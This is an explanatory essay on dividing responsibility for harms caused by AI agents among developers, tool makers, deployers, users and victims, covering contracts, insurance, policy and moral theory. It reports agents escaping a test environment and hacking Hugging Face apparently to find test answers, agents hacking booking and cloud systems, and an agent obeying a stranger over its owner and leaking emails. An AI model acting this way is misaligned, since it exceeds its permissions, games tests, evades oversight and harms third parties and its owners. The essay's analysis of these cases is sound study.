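# Assigning responsibility for harms from AI agents among actors with conflicting values

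## What does it mean to assign responsibility for harm done by an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, with little human input at each. An ordinary chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers, but an agent with access to a mailbox, a payment account or a company's files can use them directly, and the person who set the task may learn what it did only afterwards. If one of its actions does damage, assigning responsibility here means settling which people and organisations answer for the damage, in what sense, and how much of it falls to each.

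The harm can be as small as losing a place in a fitness class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The man set the goal and the agent chose the method, which several companies he had probably never thought about had made possible.

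Those companies and the user form the deployment chain, meaning all the parties who build, supply, configure, run or instruct an AI agent. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. A tool maker supplies a tool or add-on skill for the agent, such as a program for searching files. The deployer configures the agent and puts it to work or offers it to others, and the user gives it its task. A cloud provider may host the whole system. One company can fill several of these roles, and if the model can be freely downloaded, the developer may never learn who the deployer is.

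In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) sorts the same people by the stage at which they make their choices. The stages are choosing what the system will optimise for, selecting the training data, deciding where and for whom the system will run, typing the request, and watching for harm afterwards. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases by tracing these choices, but he lists four gaps, the first of which is "who owes what share when many hands build one system".

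### The database case

Suppose a developer trains a model, and a tool maker sells a program that lets an agent read, change and delete database entries. A deployer builds an agent from the two and gives it access to a customer database. A user tells the agent to tidy that database. The agent removes duplicates, as the user hoped, but it also deletes live records that one customer depends on. The records are worth 1 million dollars, and nobody can restore them.

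Nobody in the deployment chain ordered or wanted the deletion of those records. The customer did not build, configure or instruct the agent, yet bears the entire loss unless somebody else has to pay.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the customer now says that the deployer is responsible. That sentence can mean at least four things.

1. **Having caused the harm.** The deployer's conduct made the loss happen, or made it more likely than it would otherwise have been.
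2. **Deserving blame.** The deployer did something wrong and had no good excuse. People usually excuse a party that could not have known of the danger or could not have acted differently.
3. **Having had a duty to prevent it.** Guarding against this kind of loss was the deployer's job. A duty of this sort exists before anything goes wrong, and it usually comes with a role, a contract or a regulation.
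4. **Owing compensation.** The deployer has to make good some or all of the 1 million dollars.

These often go together, which is why everyday speech uses one word for them, but a person can help cause a harm without being to blame for it. The user is among the causes here, because the agent would have deleted nothing without the user's instruction. If the deployer had assured the user that the agent could not touch live records, however, "tidy the database" was a sensible instruction, and the user should not be blamed for giving it.

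An actor can also have a duty without deserving blame. If a deployer limited the agent's access, tested it for months and had staff approve every deletion, the agent might still get past these safeguards through a defect no one had ever seen. The deployer had a duty to prevent the loss and did as much as anyone could have to fulfil it. If instead the developer knew that its model sometimes deleted too much and carelessly failed to send out a warning, it broke a duty and deserves blame, even if the deployer never read such warnings and the failure therefore made no difference to the outcome.

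Compensation is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. If the deployer has insurance, the insurer pays even though it neither caused the deletion nor did anything wrong. Legislators can also decide who pays without deciding who is to blame.

Much of the argument after an accident comes from confusing these senses of responsibility. A company that says "our agent did this" admits responsibility in the first sense. Its critics may take this as an admission in the second sense, and its lawyers will worry about the fourth.

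### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The problem of many hands, a recurring difficulty in this field, arises when a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. In the database case, the developer might say that it trained the model with normal care and could not foresee every database. The tool maker might say that its delete command worked exactly as the manual described. The deployer relied on what both of them had told it, and the user relied on the deployer. Each excuse may be fairly good on its own. Yet together the four could easily have saved the records by adding a confirmation step or a backup, so the customer has reason to object if no one in particular is held responsible.

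A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions of responsibility, because the machine acted on its own. A gap could open even with one programmer and one machine, if the programmer could neither predict nor control what the machine did. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an apparent example. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting or running businesses, and it told them, among other things, that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice; the model generated it, and journalists were left asking who was legally responsible. Agents may make responsibility harder to assign, since one agent can split a task among thousands of others until, as Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar, no human can easily reconstruct who or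 what decided each step. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps are ever genuine.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A real break-in raised all of these questions within a few weeks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The company ran the test without some of the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, according to a statement it first published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It had set up a closed environment with no direct route to the internet, but the agents found a way out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

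The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions, most of which achieved nothing. The State of California later said the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The shorter figure probably leaves out the first days, when the agents were active on other services and had not yet got into Hugging Face's own machines.

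OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the task, so it held three places in the deployment chain. The agents reached the internet through a then-unknown flaw in a program made by the software company JFrog, whose role is closest to that of the tool maker in the database case. They also used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the public. That customer had never supplied, configured or instructed an OpenAI agent, so it contributed to the events from outside the chain. Forlini notes that Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was sound. Hugging Face was the victim, though its systems also had weaknesses, which it later fixed.

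Hugging Face made the first public statement, before it knew whose agents had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models. The company told its users that it had informed law enforcement and was sorry for any disruption, so the first apology came from the victim. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). In a comment that OpenAI published with its own statement, Delangue said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

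OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", which sounds like a responsibility gap, but later writes that the incident "should never have occurred", which sounds like an admission that preventing it was OpenAI's job. The facts in the account favour the second reading. In late May, a team inside the company had seen an agent get forbidden access to the internet. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls from OpenAI's public product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test, with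 the largest reduction more than 100-fold. A company facing lawsuits has little reason to exaggerate how avoidable an accident was, although it has some reason to advertise its present safeguards.

Public officials took a harder line from the start. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been "on notice of the risks" and might have broken state and federal law. They asked it to stop such tests until it could show it was able to run them in a controlled way. On 29 September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI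 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and about the place where it tested them. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed by early August that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. But OpenAI could still be at fault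 even if other laboratories had the same trouble, which hardly makes the danger harder to foresee.

How OpenAI learned of the attack is still disputed. The California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI states in its August account that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that its staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face. The order of events matters for OpenAI's reputation but less for the question of duty, because in both versions the company noticed nothing until days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

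Other questions are harder, and more facts alone would not settle them. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the main US computer-crime statute when the intruder is an autonomous agent and no human ordered the intrusion. No one has settled whether JFrog, Modal's customer or Hugging Face itself should bear any responsibility, or whether OpenAI's choices outweigh theirs so heavily that theirs hardly count. California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of gains and fines of 2,500 dollars per violation, none of which would compensate Hugging Face.

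Even within OpenAI, it is unclear who was responsible. One team saw the warning signs in May, but different people, the company's leaders, handled a related security problem in early July. According to OpenAI, the leaders did not grasp what the team had seen. The tests then resumed. Holding OpenAI responsible as a company does not solve this problem of many hands, because it does not identify which people within the company were responsible.

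Even if the parties agreed on every fact, they could still divide the responsibility differently. OpenAI ran the test to learn how dangerous its models were, and someone who prizes that knowledge will judge the decision less harshly than the 15 attorneys general did. Someone who believes that every company must secure its own systems will assign some responsibility to Modal's customer, while someone who looks first at who created the danger will not. The parties can't use the log of 17,600 actions to decide which of these considerations should count for more.

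One way to make the disagreement explicit is to score each party on several dimensions of responsibility, such as whether it met professional standards and whether it obeyed regulation. Each dimension gets a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts in the total, and the weights are published so that anyone can object to them. The choice of weights would have financial consequences, since ten percentage points of responsibility are worth 100,000 dollars in the database case. Can parties who disagree about values accept the same division of responsibility, and does writing down the weights help them?

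## How do the interests of developers, deployers, users and victims conflict?

In the database case, the customer wants $1 million and may not mind who pays it, but each of the other parties would prefer that someone else pay. Much of the conflict between them is about money, but they may also live in countries with different stakes in the AI industry, and each has different evidence about what went wrong.

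### Who pays for the model's faults

In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim records a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and universities. In this account, developers want to sell their models without much liability for what deployers do with them, and to protect their trade secrets. Deployers want to avoid liability for things they cannot control, which would include a fault in the model. Users want some assurance of protection. Victims are missing from this list, but they need somebody who can pay to be held liable.

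The participants tried several analogies, each of which favors one of the parties. If a model is like a raw material such as steel, the developer is responsible for its general soundness and little else. If it is more like a brake, a part with its own design, crash victims might trace the fault back to the part's maker. The participants also compared developers to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. A developer would accept the steel or university analogy, while a deployer would prefer the brake.

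Developers have a reason for their caution. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that providers cannot anticipate how others will deploy their AI, so they cannot quantify the risk. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, they suggest that the parties divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who initially bears it. But anyone outside the contract has no say in how the risk is divided, and Hugging Face could not have negotiated with OpenAI over a test it did not know about.

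Current contracts move most of the risk away from the developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, for setting suitable limits and for reviewing the agents' actions. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers only against claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Customers can lose the cover for output if they ignore or switch off the relevant safety features. Trial versions come with no such cover.

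Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, Anthropic supplies its models "as is", covers intellectual property claims, and limits its liability for nearly everything else to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, this limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent and could foresee the loss.

Suppose the developer in the database case sold its model on Anthropic's terms, and the deployer had paid 60,000 dollars in fees over the past year. The terms cap the developer's liability at those fees, however large the harm. If the customer wins 1 million dollars from the deployer, the deployer can recover at most 60,000 from the developer, even if a fault in the model was the main cause. It might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude liability for lost data.

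OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement has the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version appears to keep the cap, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. For shops that supply product listings, the limit in OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* is $1,000.

None of these caps binds the customer who lost the records, since a contract generally affects only the parties to it. The customer could sue the developer directly, but the deployer might then have to pay for the developer's defence and any damages. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires this for claims related to an application the deployer built on its services. Anthropic requires it for claims related to the data or instructions the deployer and its users supplied, which might well include an instruction to tidy a database. Anthropic makes exceptions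 for its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract and violations of law, but does not mention ordinary negligence. Neither company caps what the deployer owes under these clauses.

Large deployers can negotiate their contracts with developers. Norhashim reports that banks, which are directly liable for failures in their AI systems, have begun to ask developers for specific terms. Small companies and consumers often have to accept the standard terms or go without the product.

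*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a case much like that of the man in Australia and his fitness class. Alice tells her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a cloud service, which is down for maintenance, so it hacks the service and exposes other people's documents. Alice had told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. In its written reasoning, the agent mentions this instruction, but also that she was asleep and that the class would soon be full. The company that sold her the agent had warned that agents may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what their agents do.

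It is hard to see what else Alice should have done, since staying awake to watch the agent would have largely defeated the purpose of using one. The working group behind the paper included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google, though it did not speak for their employers. Its members worried that users like Alice will bear the burden if every company in the chain relies on disclaimers.

Insurance could ease the victim's worry about money, but some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard wording that most insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an American association of insurance agents, describes one that removes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and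 advertising injury", which includes libel, from a company's general liability policy. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover. The exclusions apply to any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, so they apply to practically every agent that runs on a language model. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions.

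Other policies may still cover the deleted records. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurance against data breaches and software errors has traditionally covered some AI risks, and this loss fits better under those policies. The new exclusions would matter more if an agent running a warehouse injured someone. A deployer without cover might go bankrupt before paying the victim, who would then have a good reason to pursue the developer, however small the developer's fault.

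### Countries that buy AI and countries that sell it

Victims have more trouble reaching a defendant who can pay when the AI comes from abroad. In *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, written for the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa, Rens and Haller (2025) argue that the law should hold service providers liable because they are often best placed to pay compensation. In a later brief for the institute, *Determining responsibility for agentic AI*, Haller objects that users bear the social costs while developers escape liability, and recommends holding developers responsible for "the technology they profit from". Both papers also call for ways to trace an agent's faults and to stop it while it is running.

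Singapore has been more cautious. When it launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most members of the IMDA group thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. They proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's control, access to information and closeness to the user.

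The African papers put more weight on who profits, and the Singaporean paper on who is in control. Often both criteria identify the same company. But if a developer earns a large fee from a sound model and a deployer then configures it badly, assigning responsibility by control would make the deployer liable, while assigning it by profit would make the developer pay some of the damages. The IMDA group mentions the distribution of benefits as a possible consideration, but only for harms that nobody could have foreseen.

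A country that imports AI has a reason to consider who profits when it assigns liability. Suppose the database case happens in Kenya and the developer is Californian. If the deployer bears the loss, one Kenyan company compensates another and the developer keeps its fees, but if the developer bears it, the compensation comes from abroad. California, whose jobs and taxes depend partly on such developers, has more to lose from making the developer liable. The standard contracts make matters worse for the importer. Anthropic's business customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK must take their disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, and a deployer with a claim of at most 60,000 dollars could spend much of that on lawyers.

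But importing countries also have a reason to be lenient. Some members of the IMDA group feared that broad liability could keep companies out of certain markets, and a small country can't easily replace a developer that leaves. Singapore wants its businesses to adopt agents with confidence, which may explain why it gives this risk so much weight.

African writers also disagree among themselves. Ramages, Beretta and Brink argue in *The agentic shift* that South African law already places the risks of agents on the businesses that use them. They are lawyers at the commercial firm Bowmans and address businesses, whereas Rens and Haller address lawmakers. These two groups of South African writers differ at least as much as writers in Cape Town and Singapore do, so some apparently cultural disagreement may come from the writers' professional and economic positions. Policy papers are also poor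 evidence of what a population thinks, which experiments on blame can test more directly.

### Who knows what

The IMDA group listed what each party controls, and a party's control largely determines what it can know.

| Party | What it can usually know | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, the model's known faults | The details of each deployment |
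| Tool maker | The tool's code and errors | Why the agent used the tool |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions, instructions and logs | How the developer trained the model, and its unpublished tests |
| User | The task and the visible result | Most of the steps in between |
| Victim | The damage | Nearly everything else |

A victim who sues over negligence has to show which party went wrong, but the companies being sued hold most of the evidence and may refuse to reveal their code because it is a trade secret. Even with full access, an expert may be unable to say whether the training data was at fault, because no rule sets how much data is enough. Some members of the IMDA group considered this kind of proof nearly impossible, while others replied that courts have dealt with difficult evidence before. An agent's written reasoning, like the passage about Alice being asleep, can help, but it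 does not always accurately explain why the agent acted.

The deployer can get more information than the victim but may not be free to share it. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business customer can once a year request the latest reports from independent security audits, but must keep them confidential.

A party can also gain by not knowing. Because ignorance can serve as an excuse, it may have a reason not to look for dangers. Suppose the developer in the database case thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model deletes too much, and that this fault, if it exists, will cost somebody 1 million dollars. A test that is certain to find the fault costs 10,000 dollars, and a complete repair costs 300,000. On average, testing and repairing if necessary costs the developer

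10,000 + 0.1 × 300,000 = 40,000 dollars.

Without the test, the average loss to victims is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 dollars. The test costs much less than that, so it is worth paying for when everyone's interests are counted together. But if the developer has to pay only for dangers it knew about, it loses no money by skipping the test.

Holding the developer liable for what it should have known would help if victims can prove their case. If a victim succeeds with probability p, skipping the test costs the developer 100,000 × p dollars on average. A developer that cares only about money will therefore run the test if p is above 0.4, and secrecy lowers p. A liability cap can also remove the incentive to test. If only the deployer can sue and the cap is 60,000 dollars, skipping the test costs the developer at most 0.1 × 60,000 = 6,000 dollars, so it saves money by not testing, however good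 the deployer's evidence is.

Real developers also have reputations to protect, and they run tests. But what they find can count against them. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on what the company knew about its own models. A developer that tested less, or kept worse records, would have left the state with less evidence. Deployers and users have similar temptations. A deployer can delete its logs after a week, and a user can approve an agent's requests without reading them.

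Some members of the IMDA group suggested that, because everyone now knows agents can behave unpredictably, everyone who builds, deploys or uses one may have accepted the risk. Developers already hold their customers to a similar standard. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its intellectual property cover from a customer who "should have known" that an output was likely to infringe. Treating everyone as having accepted the risk would remove much of the reward for ignorance, but it would be hard on Alice, who had the least information and had taken precautions. Lawmakers can also address the problem more directly by requiring disclosure or changing who has to prove what.

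### A stranger's secret

Conflict can also arise when two people want different things from the same agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner who configured and controlled it, but other people could also write to it.

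One of the agents, Ash, belonged to Chris. Natalie asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so after Natalie pressed it further and approved a reset more than once, it reset its entire email setup. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand. The reset did not delete the secret, because Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

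Shapira and colleagues use "values" to mean the tendencies and limits that the model's provider creates through training and the owner adds through instructions and permissions. By that definition, Natalie contributed a request but no values. The provider's training presumably made the agent obliging and discreet, and the agent's permissions allowed it to carry out the reset.

Ash probably tended to comply with whoever was writing to it, especially if that person was insistent, rather than putting a stranger's privacy above its owner's interests. It also gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him, which an agent with a firm rule about confidentiality would be unlikely to do. Shapira and colleagues write that the behaviour fits a conflict between secrecy and obedience but does not establish one.

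If Ash had run on an OpenAI service, Chris would have been responsible for actions it took "on your behalf". Yet Chris never requested the reset and was only harmed by it. Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, requested it. The provider knew nothing about either of them, but had influenced how readily Ash complied.

It is often unclear whether an artificial agent is deciding for its user or for a designer or regulator who can set the behaviour of many agents at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. Whom the agent acts for affects how much risk it should take. Suppose that skipping a confirmation step saves a user 100 dollars' worth of time but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a loss of 1 million dollars. The average loss is 50 dollars, so skipping the step gains 50 dollars on average. Over a million such tasks, a developer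 can expect about 50 disasters and a net benefit of 50 million dollars, and may decide that agents should skip the step. But a user with a single database can reasonably refuse to risk her business for 100 dollars.

Thoma thinks it is somewhat unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they did not design and that make sense only from the designer's point of view. OpenAI's terms can have this result, since the user is responsible for the agent's actions while the company's training determines much of how the agent treats risk. The unfairness would be smaller if users could set the agent's level of caution. But control over the settings is not always enough. Chris could change the instructions and permissions of his agent, Ash, and still lost its email setup because of a stranger's request.

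## Which reasons justify giving one party more responsibility than another?

Control over an agent is one reason to hold someone responsible for what it does. People give at least five others: causing the harm, foreseeing it, profiting from the agent, being best able to prevent the harm, and being able to pay for it.

To compare these reasons, suppose that the developer in the database case is a large company that found in testing that its model sometimes deletes too much, and said so in its documentation. The tool maker is a volunteer who gives the tool away. The deployer, a firm of ten people, ran the agent on live records without a backup and assured the user that those records were safe.

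### Six grounds

Causing the harm seems the most natural reason to give a party more responsibility. It fits the view that people have a right not to be harmed, so whoever harms them must put it right, even if they were not at fault. But a harm usually has too many causes for this reason alone to single out one party. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, count conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. All four parties pass that test, including the user, who did nothing wrong. Braham and van Hees therefore also require that a person had a reasonable way to avoid contributing, so a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking his life is not responsible for it.

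*Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) describes a real accident in which listing the causes does little to settle who was responsible. In 1982, a firm named Riggers was hoisting the last section of a television antenna in Texas when the bolts on a makeshift lifting device failed. The antenna collapsed and killed five people. The bolts were half as strong as they should have been, but Riggers had also underestimated the stress on them by a factor of seven. Sound bolts would have failed too, unless Riggers had chosen ones that could bear seven times the stress it had calculated. The antenna's designer, Antenna Engineering, had refused to review the lifting plan, but only the bolt maker paid anything.

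Foreseeing the harm matters to people who think responsibility should follow desert, since it seems unfair to blame someone for what they could not have known. In the database case, the developer had seen the fault in its tests. The deployer could have read about it and knew the records were live. The volunteer has a better excuse, especially if the deployer connected the tool to a more capable model than any that existed when the volunteer wrote the tool. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses such a swap for agents that attack computer systems, where the tool maker still contributes to the harm but there is less reason to blame it.

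But basing responsibility on what a party could foresee rewards parties for staying ignorant of risks. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Such a requirement would leave victims without a remedy for accidents that nobody understands well enough to expect.

Control is also a reason based on what people deserve, because people should answer only for what they could have done differently. Here the deployer had most of the control, because it set the agent's permissions. The agent's design also matters. A user has more control over an agent that copies the user's attitude to risk than over one whose attitude the developer fixes, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) calls an off-the-shelf tool.

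A rule that makes the controlling party liable gives parties a reason to give up control. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI programs could avoid liability simply by failing to control them. Antenna Engineering behaved similarly. The firm had been liable on an earlier job after it let a crew remove some parts and the crew put them back badly. In 1982 it kept out of the matter, though its engineers might have spotted the error. Lawmakers can avoid this incentive by asking how much control a party could have had, but that amounts to asking who could have prevented the harm.

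Some people think that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear the losses. Doorn mentions a related idea, that people who freely join a group and benefit from membership are partly to blame for what the group does. If profit decides responsibility, the developer and the deployer should pay and the volunteer should not. This is awkward because the volunteer would pay nothing even if a careless bug in the tool had deleted the records. Another difficulty is that the gains spread widely. The user saved some time, and the customer who lost the records may have paid less for the service because an agent ran it.

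A consequentialist, who judges a rule by its results, would naturally give more responsibility to the party best able to prevent harm. Most experts seem to favour developers here. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of risk. For nearly every kind, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible. One expert explained that developers decide the model's design and default settings. Median ratings were about as high for regulators and similar bodies, but never above "moderate" for users and affected people.

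Those ratings cover whole classes of risk and may not fit a single accident. The easiest way to save these records was a backup, which was the deployer's job. The developer could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything, which would also have protected thousands of other databases. So which party was better placed to prevent the harm depends on whether the aim is to prevent this loss or thousands like it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on the problem of many hands raises the deeper objection that the party best placed to prevent one harm might do more good by putting its effort elsewhere. Even a consequentialist therefore can't conclude that a party has a duty to prevent a harm just because it is best able to.

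The ability to compensate matters most from the victim's point of view. If the customer has a right to compensation, that right is worth little against a party with no money. The developer can pay 1 million dollars, but the ten-person deployer may not be able to. However, a party's wealth has nothing to do with its conduct. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, describe the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The safety operator in the car was the main person to blame, but Uber, which owned the car, bore the liability.

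### Desert, rights and prevention

Doorn sorts reasons of this kind into three perspectives, each with its own aim and its own test of a good answer.

| Perspective | Moral theory behind it | Aim | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit-based | Ethics of duty | To blame those who deserve it | Is it fair to the person blamed? |
| Rights-based | Ethics of rights and freedoms | To put the harm right | Did the people at risk give informed consent? |
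| Consequentialist | Consequentialism | To solve the problem and prevent harm | Does it work? |

Under the merit-based test, a person deserves blame only if they were capable of moral choice, acted freely, knew or could have known what would happen, contributed to the harm and broke a norm.

Doorn applies the three perspectives to a new sewage treatment method that engineers in the Netherlands were scaling up from a laboratory reactor to a pilot plant. The treated water might contain harmful substances that no regulation covered. Nobody looked into this, because most of the researchers thought it belonged in a later phase and the future users thought it belonged in the research phase.

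Suppose the water had later harmed some farmers. Doorn thinks that probably no individual party would have met all five conditions of the merit-based perspective, although the group as a whole had been careless. The researchers were at fault for the missing knowledge, but the plant's producers and users would have caused the damage. The rights-based perspective is simpler because it requires only that a party caused the harm. Everyone in the project agreed that the water board running the plant would be legally liable. But a water board that expects to pay for every unexpected harm may refuse to try anything new, and if everyone at risk must consent, any one of them can veto the plant.

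Consequentialists focus on who could find out about the substances before any harm occurred. Ethicists working alongside the project pointed out the neglected question, and a consultancy and the university then applied for money to study it. This is decent evidence that looking ahead can improve a technology, although it would have done little to help a farmer whose crops had already died.

The three perspectives also lead to different answers in the database case. The deployer deserves most of the blame because it promised safety and kept no backup. On the rights-based view, the customer could claim compensation from anyone who caused the loss, perhaps even the user. A consequentialist might put most of the burden on the developer, because changes to its next version could protect everybody.

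Doorn prefers the consequentialist perspective for engineering but does not think it is sufficient on its own. People who consider their duties unfair may carry them out badly, so a rule that ignores fairness may also fail to prevent harm.

### Kolt's criterion and the careful rich party

Kolt combines two of the six grounds and would compare the parties' ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it. If liability depended on blame instead, developers and deployers could point to the agent's autonomy and deny wrongdoing. The evidence for Kolt's comparison would include access to information such as safety tests, the power to change the agent, and technical and financial means. Wealth therefore counts toward both grounds, since a rich party can afford better precautions and larger damages.

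Assigning responsibility by what a party is able to do may be unfair to one that is rich but careful. Suppose that, in the database case, the developer had repaired every fault it found and supplied the model with a confirmation step for deletions, but the deployer had switched the step off to save time. The developer could still end up with the larger share of responsibility because it has more information, engineers and money. Its care would not lower that share, because the criterion measures only ability.

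Kolt leaves the careful developer some protection by treating two further questions separately: when liability should arise, and how much care the law should demand. Under US agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an employer is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. If a similar rule applied to AI, a developer that had not been negligent might not be liable. But agency law also limits this liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts this limit, and without it, being careful would protect the developer less.

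Giving the rich party a large share of responsibility can also weaken the other parties' incentives to prevent harm. Suppose the confirmation step costs the deployer 20,000 dollars a year in staff time and cuts the yearly chance of losing the records from 5 to 1 per cent. The step is worth having because it prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 dollars a year. But the deployer saves money by keeping it only if the deployer bears more than half of any loss. If the deployer's share is reduced to 30 per cent because the developer is wealthy, the step saves the deployer an average of only 12,000 dollars a year, so the deployer will switch it off.

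Making the deployer bear the whole loss might not help either. If the deployer has only 200,000 dollars and would go bankrupt after losing it, the step saves it at most 0.04 × 200,000 = 8,000 dollars. It would still switch the step off, and the customer would recover little of the loss. This limit on what a party can pay is the best argument for considering wealth when assigning responsibility.

Kolt's criterion is therefore a reasonable rule for deciding who pays the customer, but it is unfair to the careful developer as a judgement of who did wrong. Many people would read a published figure of "70 per cent responsible" as such a judgement. Kolt recognises a similar danger in holding agents made for a specialised field to a higher standard of care, because companies such as OpenAI and Google might stop making them and leave the work to poorer firms with less safe products.

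### The responsibility gap argument

All of this assumes that somebody in the chain is responsible and that the only question is how much. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Their argument comes mainly from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) and is roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
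2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does once it has adapted to its surroundings.
3. Its operators cannot do so either, because it works too fast for them or has information they lack.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias explains that the maker of an ordinary product passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A learning machine doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and its maker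 could not have foreseen this one.

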